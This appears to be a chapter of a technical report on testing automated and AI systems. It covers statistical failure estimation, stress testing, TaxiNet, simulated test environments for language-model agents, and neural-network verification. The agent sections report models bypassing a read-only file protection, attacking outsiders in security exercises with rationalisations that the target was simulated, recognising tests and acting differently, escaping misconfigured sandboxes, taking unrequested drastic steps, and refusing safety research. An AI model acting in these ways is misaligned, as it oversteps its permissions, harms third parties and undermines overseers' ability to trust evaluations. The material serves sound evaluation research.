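The small network introduced earlier computes y, the distance between x1 and x2, and fails when y is below 0.001. If both inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, we can calculate its failure rate exactly. The possible pairs form a square with sides of length 1. The failures lie in a thin strip along the diagonal, which leaves two triangles of safe pairs that fit together into a square with sides of 0.999. The failure rate is therefore 1 − 0.999², or about 0.002.

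A tester who tries 100 random pairs will see no failures about 82 per cent of the time (0.998^100), and the first failure takes about 500 tests on average. After 100 clean tests, the 3/n rule gives a limit of 3 per cent, which is correct but fifteen times the real rate of 0.2 per cent. A clean batch of 1,500 tests would lower the limit to 0.2 per cent, but a batch of that size has only a 5 per cent chance of being clean. If a developer runs the batch 14 times with new random numbers, however, the chance that at least one is clean is about even. The assessor should therefore ask to see every batch, not just the last.

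Now suppose that x1 and x2 are readings from two thermometers in the same tank. In use, they never differ by more than 0.01, and their difference is spread evenly within that limit. The network fails when the difference is below 0.001, which happens a tenth of the time. The estimate of 0.2 per cent, though correct for the simulator, is therefore fifty times too low for real use. Running more simulated tests would only make the estimate of the wrong rate more precise, and finding the mistake requires checking how the real thermometers behave.

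If nobody knows how the real inputs are distributed, reporting a range, here 0.2 to 10 per cent, is better than picking one figure. Wisakanto and colleagues cite probability bounds analysis, an established method of this kind, to support their broad bands for the risks of general-purpose AI.

### Making failures common and correcting for it

Importance sampling reduces the number of runs needed by testing dangerous situations more often than they occur, then giving each failure less weight. On the small network, a tester could draw x1 as before but always choose x2 within 0.05 of it. The network then fails in 0.001/0.05, or 2 per cent, of tests, ten times as often as with the original sampling.

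To correct for this, the tester weights each failure by its probability under the original inputs divided by its probability under the new ones. The new method draws x2 from a band one-tenth as wide as before, so each pair in the band is ten times as likely and each failure gets a weight of 0.1. The estimate is 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.002, which matches the true failure rate. This calculation ignores the edges, where part of the band falls outside the permitted range. A thousand ordinary tests would produce about two failures, too few for a useful estimate, but a thousand of the new tests produce about twenty, which makes them as informative as 10,000 ordinary tests.

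If the tester later learns about the thermometers, they can reuse the same thousand tests. Pairs that differ by less than 0.01 are five times as likely in the real tank as in the tests, so each failure now has a weight of 5 and the estimate becomes 0.02 × 5, or 10 per cent. However, the method can make this correction only if somebody knows the real distribution.

Importance sampling is also unreliable if some failures have no chance of appearing in the tests, because it misses them altogether. Suppose the network had a second fault whenever x1 was above 0.9 and x2 below 0.1. With evenly spread inputs, this would happen 1 per cent of the time. But the tester never draws such a pair, so the estimate would still be 0.002 when the true rate was 0.012, and nothing in the results would reveal the error.

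Choosing where to concentrate the tests is easy with two inputs but very hard in traffic, where every nearby car can do something different ten times a second. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues trained a neural network to make the choice. The cars around the one under test usually followed a model of ordinary traffic based on recorded driving. When one of them was in a position to cause a crash, the network set the probability that this car would do something dangerous, such as cutting in.

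Feng and colleagues trained the network by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn a higher numerical reward. This usually fails when the important events are rare, because they are lost among millions of uneventful moments. They therefore deleted the moments when no crash was near. In their basic experiment, a 400-metre drive on a two-lane highway, this removed more than 99 per cent of the time steps.

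The researchers aimed for an estimate with a margin of error of 30 per cent either way, which takes about 30 crashes if they all have equal weight. In ordinary simulated traffic, the car crashed 1.58 times per ten million runs, so reaching 30 crashes took about 190 million runs. With the trained traffic, it took about 91,000 runs on average, or 2,100 times fewer. Crashes were 20,000 times as common in the trained traffic, but the number of runs needed fell by less than that because the crashes had unequal weights, and those with little weight add little to the estimate.

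This result is convincing within the simulator because the team also ran 234 million tests in ordinary traffic and got matching crash rates, including for different types of crash. The comparison was necessary because training the network another way produced estimates that were too low.

The team then put a real car on two test tracks and surrounded it with virtual traffic. They report that 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other were enough, compared with more than 20 million on each using ordinary traffic. Nobody could run 20 million track tests to check these estimates, so they depend heavily on the weights and the traffic model being right. The tests also varied only the road layout and the behaviour of other vehicles. Feng and colleagues suggest that others could add weather and similar conditions, but this would require large amounts of data on how often those conditions occur.

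### Searching for the most likely failure

Many testing tools don't estimate a failure rate. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes three tasks: finding any failure (falsification), finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. For the small network, finding the pair (0.5, 0.5) completes the first task, and the answer to the third is 0.002. The second task has no single answer when the inputs are evenly spread, because every failing pair is equally likely.

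Falsification alone may not be very informative. Corso told Stanford HAI in *How AI Is Making Autonomous Vehicles Safer* (2022) that one can always find some freak situation in which a car in a city crashes. Yet only two of the nine available tools in the survey did more than falsification. One looked for the most likely failure, and the other estimated the probability of failure.

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely failure. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, used it on prototypes of ACAS Xa, which belongs to the same family as ACAS Xu. ACAS Xa tells pilots to climb or descend, whereas ACAS Xu can order turns, as *Collision Risk and Operational Impact of Speed Change Advisories* (2022) explains. The team had the prototype only as a compiled program and could not see its internal state. The search works as follows:

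1. It starts with one encounter between aircraft, with fixed positions, speeds and headings. For two aircraft, the team took these from a statistical model of American air traffic based on radar records.
2. In each simulated second, the pilots may turn, climb or change speed at random. The simulator generates these manoeuvres from a number called a seed, and the search chooses the seed. The same seeds always produce the same run, so the search can return to any earlier moment by replaying them.
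3. For each second, the search earns the logarithm of the probability of what the pilots did. At the end it earns a bonus if the aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically, which counts as a near mid-air collision. Otherwise it loses points in proportion to how far apart they stayed.
4. It repeats the encounter about 2,000 times and builds a tree of the seeds it has tried. At each branch it usually picks the seed with the highest value of Q + c√(ln N / n). Q is the average score after that seed, N is the number of visits to the branch, n is the number of times the search has tried the seed, and c is a constant. The second term is large for seeds that it has rarely tried, so it keeps exploring.
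5. It returns the run with the highest score.

The search uses logarithms because adding them is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. A collision that needs three manoeuvres with probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1 has a total probability of 0.025, so the search ranks it above one that needs three manoeuvres with probabilities of 0.2 each, which has a total probability of 0.008.

The search found near collisions in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft and 25 of 100 between three. Given the same computing time, ordinary random sampling found none in the two-aircraft encounters. In one case, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds a pilot took to respond, so the pilot began to climb from below the other aircraft. In some encounters between three aircraft, conflicting messages led the system to give all three the same climb rate, and they approached each other without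 separating vertically. The developers already knew about this problem and were working on it.

The 18 per cent measures how often the search succeeded, and ACAS Xa itself fails far less often. Lee and colleagues also report MIT Lincoln Laboratory's estimated rates for a later prototype and for TCAS, the system that ACAS Xa was designed to replace.

| Set of simulated encounters | Number of encounters | Near collisions per 100,000, TCAS | Near collisions per 100,000, ACAS Xa |
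|---|---|---|---|
| LLCEM | 5,956,128 | 21.8 | 17.4 |
| SAVAL | 75,173,906 | 43.6 | 36.3 |
| SA01 | 100,000 | 4,106 | 1,873 |

ACAS Xa did better than TCAS on every set, so that comparison looks reliable. But ACAS Xa's failure rate was about a hundred times as high on the third set as on the first.

Lee and colleagues also searched for encounters that one system handled safely and the other did not. In 2,700 encounters, they found 28 paths that led to a near collision with ACAS Xa but not with TCAS. Another search of the same size found 39 paths where the reverse was true. They call this result reassuring because it agrees with the earlier rates. The counts are weak support, however, because the search could return up to ten paths from one starting point, and the 28 paths came from only ten encounters.

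Even the ranking of failures by likelihood depends on the simulator. The simulated pilots sometimes flew suddenly towards another aircraft just as it was about to pass. A traffic warning would usually have alerted real pilots, but the simulator left out the effect of such warnings, so these failures are even rarer than the model predicts. The simulated pilots also always obeyed the system after a fixed delay, and the sensors had no errors, so the search could not find failures caused by disobedient pilots or noisy sensors.

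If the search finds no near collisions, the 3/n rule doesn't apply, because the runs were not independent draws from ordinary traffic. Lee and colleagues note that in such cases they cannot tell whether a near collision was impossible or the search missed one.

The standards body RTCA accepted ACAS X in September 2018. According to *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025), the ACAS Xa team conducted two major rounds of scripted flights during development, and a nine-month evaluation in real operations across the United States came later. Scripted flights can reveal faults in the system and in how engineers test it. They cannot measure how often aircraft nearly collide because, for safety, they include only a few encounters and the aircraft always stay well apart.

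### A taxiing network in a flight simulator

Random runs can both reveal failures and estimate how often they occur, but the same set of runs may do one much better than the other. Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, tested TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along a runway. A neural network uses images from a camera on the wing to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its angle to it. A conventional program uses these estimates to steer. Boeing required the aircraft to stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline.

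The team tested TaxiNet in 30-second runs in X-Plane, a commercial flight simulator, varying the starting position and angle, the clouds, the rain and the time of day. Because the aircraft could start up to 8 metres off the centreline, they gave it 10 seconds to get within 1.5 metres of it and required it to stay there. The aircraft met this requirement in only 55.2 per cent of more than 4,000 random runs, and it left the runway in 9.1 per cent.

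TaxiNet did badly in the dim light of early morning and veered off where another runway crossed and hid the markings. It was also erratic on clear afternoons, when the aircraft's shadow moved across the picture. This stopped when the team turned off shadows in the simulator. They also reran the failures they had found, using the true position and angle instead of the network's estimates. Every run then succeeded, so the fault lay in the network and not in the steering program.

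This is excellent work on finding and explaining failures. The 55.2 per cent estimate is statistically precise, with a margin of about 1.5 percentage points, but it applies only to the mix of conditions the testers chose. They spread the times evenly between 6 am and 6 pm, made it rain in a third of runs, and let the aircraft start at up to 30 degrees from the runway's direction. Real aircraft presumably start closer to the centreline, and real airports have their own weather, so the rate in use could be much better or worse.

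Fremont and colleagues then retrained the network on images from the same range of conditions. The success rate rose to 82 per cent, and the aircraft left the runway in 3.9 per cent of runs. With a version trained on extra images from around the crossing and the start of the runway, the success rate was 86 per cent and the aircraft left the runway in 0.5 per cent of runs. But the aircraft still usually strayed several metres at the crossing, and elsewhere on the runway this version did worse than the other retrained versions. When the team instead trained the 82 per cent version further with added images of the crossing, its success rate fell to 73 per cent.

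The team say that failing in 14 per cent of runs is clearly not good enough for a safety-critical system, and that TaxiNet was a prototype that nobody intended to deploy. The retrained networks could well succeed in fewer than 86 per cent of runs on a different runway, or on a real one, because they learned from the same simulated runway and range of conditions that the team used to test them.

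## Simulated environments for language-model agents

A language-model agent works by calling tools, for example to open a file, run a program or send an email, and it reads each result before choosing its next step. Following its behaviour over time therefore requires a simulator that supplies documents, error messages and colleagues, rather than the tyres and traffic of a driving simulator. A language model may well notice that its environment is simulated, which TaxiNet could not do.

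### The parts of a test environment

Every test starts with a task, such as fixing a bug, and a description of the environment. A program called a harness, or scaffold, passes the task to the model, carries out its tool calls and returns the results. According to *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026), the harness is part of what the test measures, because a restrictive one can hide the model's abilities. A finding about a model in one harness may therefore not hold in another.

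Some tests use real tools. A coding agent, for example, can have a real compiler and real files in a sandbox, an isolated computer that the testers delete afterwards. This is realistic but slow to set up, and some tools, such as a working bank account, are too risky to give an untested agent.

Mocked tools are short programs that return made-up results. In *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), they change values in the test program's memory and never contact a real service. If the agent pays a £500 bill, the tool subtracts 500 from a stored balance. Mocked tools are predictable, but someone has to build each one.

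Testers can avoid building each tool by having a second language model imitate it. The second model reads the tool's description and the agent's request, then writes a reply that the real tool might have given. Testers can imitate almost any tool this way, but the second model may still report the old balance ten steps after the agent makes a £500 payment.

Testers can check mocked and imitated tools against recordings of the real ones. *MCP-Persona* (2026) compares 14 simulated tools from Lark, a workplace app, with 50 recorded exchanges, half of which had failed. Each comparison starts from the state the real app was in. Tools built from documentation alone gave generic errors where the real server gave specific codes. That could change an agent's behaviour, since "permission denied" calls for a different response from "unknown error". *EnvSimBench* (2026) applies a similar check to language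 models that imitate environments, using steps whose right answer a program can compute.

The harness records everything in a transcript, including the model's written reasoning if the developer makes it available. A grader then scores the transcript. The grader can be a person, another language model with written criteria, or a program that checks whether a file has changed.

### One run from prompt to score

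*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) tested whether coding agents overstep their instructions. In one scenario, a language model called the auditor simulates both the user and the tools. For example, the auditor might ask the agent to add discount codes to a web shop, which requires editing one particular file.

The agent asks to read the file, and the auditor makes up suitable contents. The agent then submits its edit, and the auditor returns an error because the file is read-only. The agent could report the problem and ask what to do, or remove the protection and make the edit anyway. The auditor replies to whatever the agent does, and the run ends after at most three exchanges.

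Another language model, the judge, then reads the transcript and decides whether the agent did anything to make the protected file writable or to write its contents in another way. If the agent did, the scenario's failure count goes up by one. The judge also marks close calls.

Lim and Neo ran three such scenarios 100 times each on three models, for 900 runs in total. They also tested the scenario with the read-only file after adding a written project rule against bypassing the protection. Two models then stopped bypassing it entirely, but Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, still sometimes did. Removing the protection is clearly a failure when the rule is present, but debatable without it, because files are sometimes read-only by accident.

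### From ToolEmu to automated auditors

Ruan and colleagues released ToolEmu, an early system with imitated tools, in 2023. It used GPT-4 to imitate 311 tools in 144 test cases. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reports that a ToolEmu test took about 15 minutes, compared with about 8 hours in a real sandbox, and that human reviewers judged that 68.8 per cent of the failures ToolEmu found were real-world risks.

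So almost a third of the reported failures were doubtful, which is tolerable if people review each one before anyone acts on it. But the 68.8 per cent figure does not account for the failures ToolEmu missed, so a developer could not use it to show that an agent was safe.

Newer systems automate the whole test. Anthropic released Petri in October 2025 with 111 "seeds", short instructions that tell an auditor model what situation to create. The auditor invents the details, simulates the user and the tools, and can roll the conversation back to try a different approach. A judge model then scores the transcript for behaviours such as deceiving the user or cooperating with harmful requests.

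Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) raised the number of seeds to 181. Two auditors tried each seed on every model, which produced 362 transcripts per model. Three judges scored each transcript, for 1,086 scores per model. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. It later handed development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that outsiders would see the results as neutral.

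Petri's flexibility makes it hard to repeat a test exactly. *Improving Petri scheming audits with environment blueprints* points out that the auditor invents the data, the user's replies and sometimes the harness again for each run. If an agent behaves well in one run and badly in the next, the cause could be the agent or a difference in what the auditor invented. Keeping the harness fixed removes some of this variation.

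The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, built such a harness on top of Petri. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) used it to place four models as research assistants inside an AI company and give them chances to sabotage safety research. They found no confirmed sabotage, although two of the Claude models often refused to do the research. The team caution that these tests would miss a model that sabotaged research only when it was confident of not being caught.

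### When the model recognises the test

Unlike driving software, a language model might behave better if it recognises that it is in a simulator. Researchers call a model's ability to recognise a test "evaluation awareness".

In 2025, Needham and colleagues tested how well nine leading models could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use, using 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. They scored the models by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best score was 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work.

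Li and colleagues repeated the exercise with newer material and 12 models, which scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Within each commercial family, the newest model did best. All the models they compared tended to rate real conversations as more genuine if Claude had written the replies, so a careless comparison may partly measure writing style. Prompt format can also distort the scores. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), the best open model scored only 0.622 once the comparison controlled for it.

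Training can make models mention tests more often. Schoen and colleagues, at OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research, reported in September 2025 that the rate rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent in one experimental training run. Li and colleagues, citing Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, give a rise from 20 to 80 per cent over the course of training. The percentages come from different tests, so only the direction of the change is comparable.

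By 2026, signs that models recognised tests were affecting safety assessments. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites an Anthropic document in which an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test. At AISI, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated security exercises and counted how often they attacked people outside the exercise (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, 2026). Anthropic's Mythos 5 did so in 60 per cent of runs and its later Opus 5.5 in none. But the later Anthropic models were also much more likely to suspect that their alignment was being tested, so the team could not confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment.

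### How an assessor detects recognition

The simplest method is to search the transcripts for remarks about being in a test. In Souly and colleagues' scenarios, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 36.3 per cent of cases when it reasoned before answering, and an early version of Opus 4.5 did so in 17.1 per cent. GPT-5 never did, but the team could not see its reasoning. Because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it, this method gives a minimum for how often models recognise tests.

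An assessor can also ask the model afterwards whether it was in a test. This gives something closer to a maximum for how often the model noticed, since a model that cannot tell when asked is unlikely to have noticed unprompted. In Järviniemi and colleagues' runs, Mythos 5 mentioned an alignment test 2 per cent of the time, but identified one 45 per cent of the time when asked about the purpose of the exercise. Even the higher figure is reliable only if the model answers honestly, which Li and colleagues say nobody has tested.

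An assessor with access to a model's weights can look for signs in its internal activity that it recognizes a test. A simple probe could distinguish test prompts from real ones to some degree in all six models studied in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), but a probe cannot show that a model uses this information.

### Making the environment more realistic

Souly and colleagues distinguish recognition caused by the environment, such as a tool that gives implausible replies, from recognition caused by the task. Better engineering can fix the tool but can't do much about a task that rarely occurs in real life, such as retraining one's own replacement.

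The harness made ordinary coding tasks look almost real. When shown one real transcript and one from the harness, the best model identified the test transcript only 62 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Models recognised the sabotage scenarios more easily, often because the stakes were unusually high.

Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, tried to make the auditor's actions more realistic. Before each action, the auditor wrote several drafts, and a copy of the model under test criticised them and picked the one most like real use. The researchers then showed the model two complete transcripts, one from a test and one from real use, and asked which was more realistic. If it could not tell them apart, it would choose the test transcript half the time.

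| Model under test | Test chosen as more realistic, ordinary Petri | With criticism and redrafting |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |

This is progress, but all four models could still usually tell they were being tested. Meridian Labs' *How Dish Differs from Petri* describes running the model inside the software its users have, which also helps with coding tasks. That software, called the harness, supplies its own instructions and tools, so the auditor no longer has to invent them.

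Lim and Neo got closer by starting from recorded sessions of people working with a coding agent. The auditor took over partway through, so it only had to continue a session that had begun as a real one. A judge preferred the resulting transcripts to other real ones 42 per cent of the time, compared with 43 per cent for the original sessions and 29 per cent for Petri tests written from scratch. These percentages are not included in the table above because the comparison used only ten original sessions and a different kind of judge.

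Greater realism also changes what a test measures. In ordinary Petri tests, much of GPT-5.5's misbehaviour consisted of drastic steps nobody had requested, such as emailing a regulator. It took them when it had proof of wrongdoing, a blunt order to keep quiet and nobody else to contact. The more realistic tests never combined these conditions, so GPT-5.5's score improved although the model had not changed. Sonnet 4.6's score worsened. It refused openly harmful requests but often went along with harm hidden in routine work, which only the more realistic tests included.

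### Whether recognition changes behaviour

A model may recognise a test without behaving any differently. To find out whether recognition affects its behaviour, researchers have to change how the model interprets its situation and see whether its actions change. One way is to add or delete remarks about testing in the model's reasoning.

*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites two such experiments. Schoen and colleagues found that these edits changed how often a model acted covertly, while Knecht and colleagues found that they had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight reasoning models. In March 2026, Anthropic gave its auditor real instructions, tools and code. Models then chose the test as more realistic 32.8 per cent of the time, up from 4.6 per cent, but they cheated on their tasks about as often as before.

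The effect therefore seems to depend on the model and the behaviour, and an assessor has to measure it each time. A model may behave better than usual if it thinks someone is judging its character, so that the test underestimates the danger, or worse if it thinks its surroundings are fake and expects no consequences. In Järviniemi and colleagues' tests, the 32 per cent rate of attacks on outsiders by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is hard to interpret because the model stated in 89 per cent of its runs that its tool results were fabricated.

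However, Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating such failures as important evidence, partly because some models also claim to be in a simulation during real use.

### Checking that the sandbox is closed

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that agents in misconfigured evaluations had reached real systems. That same month, AISI found that models in its own security tests had acted against uninvolved real people and organisations. Järviniemi and colleagues also cite incidents involving models from OpenAI, Meta and Google.

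An assessor should therefore treat isolation as a safety claim that needs its own evidence. Before a run, testers can check that no password or key in the sandbox works on a live service, and that they cannot reach an outside machine of their own from inside the sandbox. A blocked connection shows only that one route is closed. During the run, testers can record network traffic from outside the sandbox, where the agent cannot alter the record. They need to repeat the checks whenever someone changes the configuration.

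Järviniemi and colleagues give a strong reason not to rely on the agent's judgement. They recreated the AISI incident with simulated tools and no internet access, and added to Mythos 5's notes up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that its target was a real person outside the exercise. The model carried on in every run they observed, although when asked separately it often said that doing so would harm someone. When the notes also told it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. It often justified itself with poor arguments that the target was simulated. A monitor that reads the agent's reasoning might accept those arguments, so the barrier has to hold whatever the agent believes.

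### Errors by the grader

Language-model graders make mistakes, and these matter most when real failures are rare. Suppose an agent misbehaves in 10 of 1,000 runs. The grader catches 9 of the 10 but wrongly flags 2 per cent of the 990 good runs, which is about 20. Only 9 of its roughly 29 flags are correct, and a report based on the flags would put the agent's rate of misbehaviour at about three times its true value.

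In AISI's sabotage tests, every flagged transcript that people reviewed was a false alarm. The models had usually given reasonable grounds for doing a task in a less than ideal way.

Reviewing the flagged transcripts removes false alarms but cannot reveal the tenth failure, which the grader missed. To find missed failures, someone has to read a random sample of the transcripts that passed. If 300 of these contained no failures, the 3/n rule would put the upper bound on the rate of missed failures at about 1 per cent, which still allows nearly ten in the thousand runs.

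Ahlqvist and colleagues compared several graders with human labels on 65 transcripts and found that graders did better when they scored one quality at a time. But they chose transcripts that at least one grader had flagged for evaluation awareness, so the comparison could not reveal cases that every grader missed. No human checked their scores for misbehaviour.

When an agent fails a test, the written criteria are sometimes at fault. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* describes a flight-booking test in which Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy and solved the customer's problem, but failed the test. Whether that counts as a failure depends on whether the claim being tested was about obeying the policy's intent or serving the customer. Evaluators can tell which the agent did only from the transcript.

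### Why coverage has no percentage

A test suite for ACAS Xu can cover a stated share of its input ranges because those ranges have limits. An agent that accepts any written request has an unknown and probably unlimited number of possible inputs, so no one can calculate what share of them Petri's 181 seeds cover.

A suite's overall failure rate also depends on its mix of scenarios. In Lim and Neo's tests, the share of runs with the behaviour in question ranged from 1 to 94 per cent, and the scenario largely determined the order of magnitude. Suppose a model fails 1 per cent of the time in one scenario and 94 per cent in another. Its failure rate would be 47.5 per cent on a suite with equal numbers of each, but 10.3 per cent on a suite with nine of the easy scenario for every hard one. Anthropic makes this point about Petri, whose mix of seeds it calls "largely arbitrary", and advises readers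 to compare models with each other instead of relying on the absolute scores.

An assessor can still report how much of a written list of test conditions was covered. Souly and colleagues built their scenarios from four factors: the purpose of the research, the method, whether the work threatened to replace the model, and whether a user was present. They can therefore state which combinations they ran. They did not run the general research tasks without a user, and a reader can judge whether that gap matters for the agent's intended use.

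## Proving properties of a neural network

A claim about every input in a range needs a proof. For a network with two inputs, the proof fits on a page, and the tools for larger networks use the same steps.

### The small network by hand

The small network computes y = ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2 − x1), with both inputs between 0 and 1. The simplest way to bound y is to apply the formula to ranges instead of single values, as a static analyser does with ordinary code. The difference x1 − x2 lies between −1 and 1, so its ReLU lies between 0 and 1. The same is true of x2 − x1. Adding the two ranges puts y between 0 and 2.

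These interval bounds are correct but loose. For y to reach 2, x1 − x2 and x2 − x1 would both have to equal 1, which is impossible because each is the negative of the other. The calculation did not track that relationship, just as the analyser in the clock example did not track the relationship between `start` and `end`. Interval bounds therefore cannot prove that y ≤ 1.5, even though this is true.

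A relaxation keeps the connection by replacing each ReLU with straight lines. For z between −1 and 1, the graph of ReLU(z) is flat up to zero and then rises to 1. A straight line from (−1, 0) to (1, 1) never falls below it, so ReLU(z) ≤ (z + 1)/2. Together with the lower limits ReLU(z) ≥ 0 and ReLU(z) ≥ z, this line encloses the graph in a triangle. Using the upper line for both ReLUs gives:

y ≤ (x1 − x2 + 1)/2 + (x2 − x1 + 1)/2 = 1

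The inputs cancel, and the bound is exact, since y = 1 at (1, 0). This proves y ≤ 1.5.

The triangle relaxation is sometimes too loose to prove a true claim, such as y + x1 + x2 ≤ 2. It shows that each of the three terms is at most 1, so it bounds the sum only by 3. Splitting the claim into two cases proves it. If x1 ≥ x2, the second ReLU is zero and y = x1 − x2, so the sum is 2·x1, which is at most 2. If x1 < x2, the sum is 2·x2, which is also at most 2.

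Within each case the network is a linear formula, so the same split proves or disproves any claim made up of linear inequalities about the inputs and the output. For example, y ≤ 1.5 holds because y is either x1 − x2 or x2 − x1, and neither can exceed 1. The requirement that y ≥ 0.001 is false because the smallest value of x1 − x2 in the first case is 0, which occurs when x1 = x2. Running the network on (0.5, 0.5) confirms that y = 0.

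### Incomplete and complete methods

Like a sound code analyser, a sound verifier never certifies a false claim. A complete verifier always proves or refutes a claim, given enough time. Interval bounds and the triangle relaxation are sound but incomplete. For the claim y ≥ 0.001, both give a lower bound of 0, which neither proves nor refutes it, so the verifier returns "unknown".

Incomplete methods are fast because they need only a few passes through the network. But in a deep network, each layer starts from the loose ranges of the layer before, so the ranges get looser with each layer. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) warns that over-approximation can cause these methods to make "stupid mistakes", but says they work well in practice.

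Complete methods add case splits, and there are three common ways to organise them. Branch and bound first computes bounds that take little compute for the whole input range. If these don't settle the claim, it splits the problem, either on the sign of one ReLU's input or by cutting an input range in half, and computes new bounds for each part. It drops any part where the new bounds prove the claim and keeps splitting the rest.

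Mixed-integer programming gives each ReLU a switch, s, which must be 0 or 1. If z between −1 and 1 goes into the ReLU and r comes out, the constraints are:

r ≥ 0, r ≥ z, r ≤ s, r ≤ z + 1 − s

These constraints force r to be 0 when s = 0 and to equal z when s = 1. General optimisation software searches for switch settings and inputs that violate the claim. If s could also take fractional values, adding the last two constraints would give r ≤ (z + 1)/2, which is the triangle again, so the difficulty comes entirely from requiring s to be 0 or 1.

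The third approach, satisfiability modulo theories (SMT), encodes the network and the negation of the claim as one large logical formula. Any input that satisfies the formula is a counterexample. If the solver shows that no such input exists, the claim holds.

In the worst case, a verifier has to consider all 2^n on-off patterns of a network's n ReLUs, which is far too many even for ACAS Xu. Verifiers can often avoid most of these cases, because they don't need to split a ReLU into two cases once the bounds show that its input is always positive or always negative. The small network has two ReLUs, but two cases were enough instead of four.

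No known method is fast on every network. Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that checking a network with ReLUs is NP-complete. Their proof combines small pieces of network such as 1 − ReLU(1 − (a + b + c)). When a, b and c are each 0 or 1, this piece equals 1 if at least one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise, so it computes "a or b or c". Combining such pieces turns a standard logic puzzle, called 3-SAT, into a question about a network. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore solve every such puzzle quickly, and most computer scientists believe that no program can. The proof does not establish how long a particular network will take to check.

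### Reluplex and ACAS Xu in 2017

Before 2017, dedicated tools had handled only very small networks, such as those with 10 to 20 units in a single hidden layer. Katz and colleagues then applied Reluplex to larger networks, the 45 used in ACAS Xu. Reluplex is an SMT solver built on the simplex method, a standard algorithm for systems of linear inequalities.

Reluplex treats the value going into a ReLU and the value coming out as separate variables, and at first lets them violate the ReLU constraint. It then repairs one violated constraint at a time, which may break others. It splits on a ReLU only after repairing it five times without lasting success. This saved a lot of work, because splitting on about a tenth of the ReLUs often determined the state of all the others.

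In a test of eight simple questions about two of the networks, Reluplex answered all eight, taking at most 93 seconds on each. The best of five established general-purpose solvers answered three, with a limit of four hours per question.

The team then checked ten properties that were more realistic. Each network gives every advisory a score, and the system chooses the advisory with the lowest score. The table shows seven of the ten properties, and its times cover only the networks for which Reluplex reached an answer.

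| Property | Networks | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distant, much slower intruder: "clear of conflict" scores below a set limit | 45 | Proved on 41, timed out on 4 | 110 hours |
| Similar encounter: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Refuted on 35, proved on 1 | 23 hours |
| Intruder straight ahead: never "clear of conflict" (first version) | 42 | Proved on all | 8 hours |
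| Intruder straight ahead: never "clear of conflict" (second version) | 42 | Proved on all | 3.5 hours |
| Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | Timed out | – |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left": only "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | Refuted | 11 hours |

Reluplex also proved the other three, which concerned one network each and took between 5.5 and 50 hours.

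The two refuted properties had different consequences. For the last one in the table, Reluplex found an input where the network's output differed from the lookup table it was meant to reproduce. Simulations had already shown the same discrepancy, and the team said retraining would address it. The 35 refutations of the second property were acceptable. The networks have a strong bias towards repeating their previous advisory, so an aircraft that is already turning may continue to turn even when the intruder is far away. Recognizing that the specification was too strict required a person who understood the system.

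Katz and colleagues also tested local robustness, meaning that small changes to the inputs at one particular point never change the advisory. At one of five points they examined, changing each input by up to 0.025 could not change the advisory, but changes of up to 0.05 could. Proving such a claim for every point at once requires two copies of the network side by side, and they managed this only for small networks.

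### Verifiers in 2026

Developers of verifiers have competed on shared problems every year since 2020, and the organisers now run all the tools on hardware of equal cost. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on the latest round, in which thirteen tools took part. The competition's set of 186 ACAS Xu claims uses the same ten properties, including the one on which Reluplex ran out of time. With a limit of 116 seconds per claim, three tools settled all 186, proving 139 and refuting 47. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled many of them in about two seconds each. Some of the gain over Reluplex comes from faster hardware, but α,β-CROWN also combines quickly computed linear bounds with branch and bound in a way that suits graphics processors.

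Across the main track, α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of 3,373 claims, or 94 per cent. The networks ranged from about 100 parameters (weights and similar trained numbers) to 138 million. These are its results on some of the benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Proved | Refuted | Not settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
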